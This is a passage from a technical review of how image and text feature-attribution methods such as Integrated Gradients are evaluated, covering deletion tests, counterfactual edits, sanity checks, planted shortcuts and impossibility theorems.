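Deletion and insertion are the most common ways to run the second check on images. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 ways of replacing pixels, including black, average colours, noise and shuffled patches. It scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using the ResNet50 network. The methods' deletion ranking changed substantially with the replacement, so a researcher could choose a replacement that made a favoured method look good.

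Picard and colleagues show that, even for the same linear model, the best-scoring attribution method depends on how the test changes the pixels. If a test replaces pixels with zero, removing pixel i lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ, its slope times its value. IG from a black baseline ranks the pixels by this product, so it gets the best possible deletion score, as do three other methods. If the test instead adds random noise to a pixel, the change in output depends on the slope but not on the pixel's original value. They prove that two methods based on slopes alone then score best.

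The second result seems to contain a slip. The specified noise is never negative, so adding it to a pixel with a positive slope raises the output. Taken literally, the result implies that the best deletion order starts with the most negative slopes, not the largest. This doesn't rescue the deletion test, because only one version depends on the pixel's value.

Insertion rankings were much more stable, but for a bad reason. Insertion starts from a fully replaced image, and about 80 percent of the score came from images far from the training data, as measured by the network's own features. Methods scored well if they quickly made the image more like the training data. Most of the deletion score came from images that still resembled real ones.

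Picard and colleagues argue against replacing pixels with realistic content from an image generator. They use the well-known example of a network that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A generator filling in the snowy area will draw more snow, so the evidence the test was meant to remove stays in the image. If the generator replaces the dog instead, it may add snow there too. The hospital tag would cause the same problem whenever the generator put it back.

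Their remedy is a replacement image that depends on the network but not on the photograph. They search for an image x that minimises

‖h(x)‖²

where h(x) is the list of activations in the network's second-to-last layer. To keep the image fairly natural, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at its average in the data and search only over how the frequencies line up. If all the activations reach zero, nothing in the image can favour one class over another, and only the constant terms in the final layer remain.

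This replacement removed more information for a given departure from the training data than the usual ones did, but that doesn't show the resulting rankings are right. Picard and colleagues also acknowledge that the search may not find the best image. The guarantee covers only the complete image, whereas a deletion test mixes pieces of it with a photograph. It seems reasonable to use such a replacement alongside others and to distrust any ranking that holds under only one of them.

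*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that a masked image may produce the original prediction by a different internal route. An attribution chosen because it preserves the output would then describe how the network handles masked images rather than how it handled the original.

### Tests that use realistic edits

Text is a good place to try realistic replacements, because language models can rewrite a sentence fluently. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, trained a second language model as an editor. The test has four steps:

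1. An attribution method ranks the words that led the model to its label.
2. The researchers hide the top 10 percent.
3. The editor fills the gaps so as to suggest a different label.
4. If the model's label doesn't change, they hide another 10 percent and try again, up to half the text.

The fewer words the editor needs, the better the attribution method.

The edited sentences were natural, as measured by the probability the model assigned them. For a general-purpose version of Gemma, a small Google model, and rankings by gradient size, 95 percent of the sentences with mask symbols were less probable than nearly all the originals, compared with 1 to 8 percent of the edited sentences. Different editors also produced similar rankings of attribution methods, while cruder replacements produced conflicting ones. For a version of Gemma trained specifically on the task, the choice of replacement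 hardly mattered.

IG did badly, scoring slightly worse than a random ranking. On short film reviews, with the specially trained Gemma and one of the editors, the average share of hidden words was 45.7 percent for IG, 44.6 percent for a random ranking and 33.5 percent for gradient size. However, this test ran IG from a baseline of zeros with only five steps, fewer than it usually needs.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's method of comparing two labels also has a problem. They computed an IG map for each label, scaled both maps to the same length and then subtracted one from the other. This scaling can erase the information the test needs. Suppose the text has two words and the labels' maps are (3, 4) and (6, 8). The difference is (−3, −4), but after scaling, both maps become (0.6, 0.8) and the difference is zero. KernelSHAP, the only other method treated this way, also did no better than chance on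 these reviews, so the result is weak evidence about IG.

They warn that the editor may exploit a shortcut to change the label. That isn't necessarily a problem when the aim is to find out what the model uses, but it would be if someone treated the edited text as a causal counterfactual.

#### Chest X-rays

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, used realistic edits to improve on plain overlap with an outline. The models in this case answer written questions about a scan, such as whether it shows an enlarged heart. The researchers kept a case only if it passed three tests:

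- The model answered correctly.
- When an image editor called RadEdit removed the finding from the region experts had marked, the model changed its answer.
- When RadEdit altered the rest of the scan, the model kept its answer.

This is an advance because it shows that the marked region affects the model. In the lesion-and-tag example, if the model answers "yes" whenever the logit is above 0, removing the lesion leaves the logit at 3 and the answer at "yes", so the filter would reject the case. A plain overlap test would have given a high score to the map that did not show the tag.

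The filter can still accept an incomplete reference. Suppose a model finds disease only when both the lesion and the tag are present. Removing the lesion changes the answer. If the editor redraws the tag when it alters the background, the answer stays the same, so the case passes even though the tag was necessary. The filter could also miss a small contribution from the background, because it checks only whether a yes-or-no answer changes.

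Few cases met the criteria. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only 2.3 percent were both correct and grounded in the marked region. The final collection has 3,940 cases across all six models and two ways of answering. Its results apply to the minority of answers that depend on the expected evidence.

None of the 11 existing attribution methods did well at finding the marked region. IG's average overlap with it was 13 percent, measured as the area shared by the two regions divided by the area they cover together. Much of the low score was due to the fixed threshold that turned each heatmap into a box. When Xiong and colleagues tuned the threshold on separate cases, IG's overlap doubled to 26 percent, slightly ahead of the two other methods they retuned. On one of the three image collections, a method that highlighted almost everything scored 39 percent because the marked regions there were large.

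Their own method, MedFocus, reached 38 percent on average. It divides the scan into 11 anatomical regions, blacks out each region or a preset group of them, and reports whichever most reduces the probability of the model's answer. Replacing the black boxes with realistic RadEdit changes lowered the overlap to 32 percent, even though RadEdit had also been used to select the test cases. Blacking out a region removes everything in it, which may help when the aim is only to find the region. As a control, they blacked out another area of the same size, and the probability fell far less. None of the 11 methods tested was IG from a counterfactual baseline, so this benchmark would be a natural next test for it.

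### Randomising the model's weights

The third check, which Shih and colleagues applied to GANMEX, comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). That paper randomised the weights either cumulatively, layer by layer, or in one layer at a time.

The result depends on the images, though. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so an attribution method may highlight it even for a random network. They built pictures by placing two photographs side by side and letting only one determine the label. Guided backpropagation, an attribution method that had failed the original check, highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for a random one. The simple gradient also passed, so they conclude that the check may be too weak to choose between methods. *Shortcomings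 of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) adds that the original comparisons ignored the sign of the attributions, and that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights.

Counterfactual baselines complicate the check further. If the lesion and tag have random weights of −0.4 and 0.7, the attributions with the baseline (0, 1) change from (1, 0) to (−0.4, 0). If we ignore sign and scale, this map is identical to the original, as it would be for any weights as long as the lesion's isn't zero. With the baseline (0, 0), the attributions change from (1, 3) to (−0.4, 0.7), which is clearly different.

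The baseline alone determined where attribution could appear in the first map, so the location is not a discovery about the model, although the map isn't wrong. To separate the baseline's influence from that of the gradients, one can randomise the weights and run the test twice, once with the original baseline and once with a new one for the random model. Only the first run isolates the gradients. The GANMEX test mixed the two influences because its baselines degraded along with the classifier.

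### Planted shortcuts and known rules

Adding a tag to every diseased scan doesn't guarantee that a model will use it, because the model can learn from the lesions instead. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) solves this by first reassigning the labels, which weakens their connection with the original content, and then adding a mark that matches the new labels. If a coin toss decided the new labels, a model that ignored the mark would be right about half the time. High accuracy then shows that the model uses the mark, so an attribution method should credit the pixels that the mark changed.

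To test a counterfactual baseline this way, researchers should compare the scan from before they added the mark, which is an exact counterfactual, with a counterfactual produced by the generator. If IG finds the mark with the exact baseline but misses it with the generated one, the generator is at fault. If IG misses the mark with both, something is wrong with the attribution or the experiment. The artificial tumours of Geiger and colleagues also gave them an exact baseline, but they planted the disease rather than a shortcut, so their test couldn't show whether a healthy-looking baseline would hide a shortcut.

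Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models that verifiably relied on planted shortcuts. The explanations they tested, including attributions, were ineffective at revealing a shortcut when the user didn't know about it in advance. Shortcuts with no obvious shape, such as a blurred background, were especially hard to detect. Attributions also sometimes pointed to a shortcut in models that didn't use it, so a planted-shortcut test needs a control model trained without the shortcut.

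#### Networks built by hand

A trained model may have learned something its makers didn't intend. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by setting the weights of 14 networks by hand instead of training them. Each network detects one pattern of atoms in a molecule. The networks made no mistakes on millions of real molecules, so if an attribution method credits the wrong atoms, the method is at fault.

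IG did better than every other method tried. When the networks had a smooth final step, IG ranked every atom of the pattern above every other atom, in every molecule tested, for 11 of the 14 networks. When the final step took a maximum, it did so for only one, partly because the gradient then flows to just one copy of the pattern when a molecule has several.

The remaining errors are instructive. In two molecules, IG gave a carbon atom outside the pattern more credit than some atoms in it, although fading this carbon in or out never changed the prediction. A small function shows how this can happen:

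f(a, b) = min(1, a·(1 + b))

Here *a* is the pattern and *b* is the irrelevant atom, and each is either 0 or 1 in a real molecule. The output is 1 if *a* is present and 0 if it isn't, regardless of *b*. But on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), *b* makes the output rise faster until the output reaches 1, when both features are at about 0.62. IG adds up the slopes along this line and credits 0.81 to *a* and 0.19 to *b*.

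A baseline that removed only the pattern would be (0, 1), and IG would then give full credit to *a* and none to *b*. This is the best case for a counterfactual baseline, and hand-built networks would be a clean way to test it. Matuszek and colleagues used only the zero baseline.

Matuszek and colleagues also built a second network that gives the same predictions for real molecules but passes redundant messages between neighbouring atoms. On this network, IG spread credit well beyond the pattern. The two networks' predictions differ only on the partly faded molecules that IG passes through, which no chemist would give them. Matuszek and colleagues say this shows that a failure can occur, not how often it does in trained networks, and they warn against using WOMBAT to rank methods.

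### When repeated runs disagree

The fifth check starts by comparing total credit. In the lesion example, the two generators leave totals of 1 and 4, so they removed different things and their maps explain different changes. If the totals agree but the maps don't, noise from the generators is a more likely explanation. Swapping baselines between patients tests whether a baseline's resemblance to the patient's own image matters. Shuffling tested the same thing for noise images and did not worsen the results. Samples from one generator can agree closely and still share an error.

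Retraining the model can change the map too. If the lesion and the tag always occurred together in the training data, models that computed 4·lesion, 4·tag or 1·lesion + 3·tag would fit it equally well. Their attributions from (0, 0) are (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 3). *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no method can fully rank features this closely related while staying both faithful to each model and stable across equally good ones. Averaging over many models restores stability but gives up the ranking within the related group. Faithfulness matters more than stability when someone is checking the one model a hospital has installed.

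### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A more general objection applies to IG with almost any baseline. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attributions from a large class of methods can be no better than random guessing at predicting what a model does near an input, such as whether raising one feature slightly would raise the output.

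The theorem has four conditions:

- The method satisfies completeness.
- The method is linear, which here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. IG and Shapley values satisfy both conditions.
- For the feature in question, the baseline lies outside the small range of values that the question is about.
- The possible models include enough functions made of straight pieces. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition easily.

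The proof works by changing the model away from the inputs that the question concerns. In an example with one feature, the input is 1 and the baseline is 0. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B rises from 0 to 1.2 as x goes from 0 to 0.8, then falls with a slope of −1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both. But raising x slightly above 1 increases the output of A and decreases the output of B.

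Such a pair exists for any two kinds of local behaviour and any attribution value. For any rule a user applies to the attributions, the guaranteed rate of detecting one behaviour and the guaranteed rate of correctly recognising the other add up to at most 100 percent. A rule guaranteed to detect the first behaviour 90 percent of the time can be guaranteed to recognise the second no more than 10 percent of the time, which a biased coin could match. A positive score therefore doesn't mean that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a zero doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature.

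Sarpong and Commey's summary of the theorem, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, isn't quite right. IG satisfies the theorem's requirements, but they don't make it informative about local changes. The ordinary gradient is reliably informative about sufficiently small changes, even though it isn't complete.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) explains part of the conflict with a model that outputs 1 when x₁ is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. No feature has any local effect at an input well above 0, so a purely local method should give every feature zero credit. But completeness requires the credits to add up to 1 when the baseline is negative, so no method can meet both requirements.

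Because a theorem about the worst possible model might not matter for real ones, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether attributions could be used to infer which way a feature would move the output, and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. IG and Shapley values were close to random guessing in almost every case. Simple gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image test evaluated single pixels, which is harsher than the way most people read a heatmap. The IG baselines were all zeros or all minimum values, so these experiments don't cover counterfactual baselines.

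#### Whether a nearby baseline escapes

A counterfactual baseline might break the third condition. If the baseline in the one-feature example were 0.9 and the question were about values between 0.9 and 1.1, the theorem would no longer apply. The attributions would be 0.1 for model A and −0.1 for model B, correctly distinguishing the two models.

In practice, this exception helps little. A counterfactual scan leaves most features at their original values, and for those the third condition fails, so the theorem does not apply to them. But IG always gives unchanged features zero, so the tag gets zero from the baseline (0, 1) whether its weight is 3, 0 or −50. For the features that do change, the healthy value usually lies well outside the range of a small change, so the theorem still applies.

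The exception is a question about the baseline value itself. If the input and baseline differ in only one feature, that feature's attribution equals the change in output from setting it to its baseline value, for every possible model. If they differ in many pixels, completeness gives the exact effect of changing all of them together, but it doesn't guarantee that any pixel's share is correct. Using a method the theorem doesn't cover doesn't by itself provide that guarantee.

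Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the question first and then running the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. To find out with over 90 percent reliability whether a 5 percent change in ten pixels can move the output by more than 1 percent, they need about 20,000 runs, even for a model whose output changes no faster than its input. By their formula, a single pixel would need only about five runs, and the total grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

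Counterfactual edits can greatly reduce the computation the direct approach needs, because they replace thousands of possible pixel changes with a few meaningful ones. For the patient with the lesion and the tag, three more runs are enough. The logit is 3 without the lesion, 1 without the tag and 0 without either. These results show how much the model relies on each feature and that the two don't interact, and obtaining them requires no gradients.
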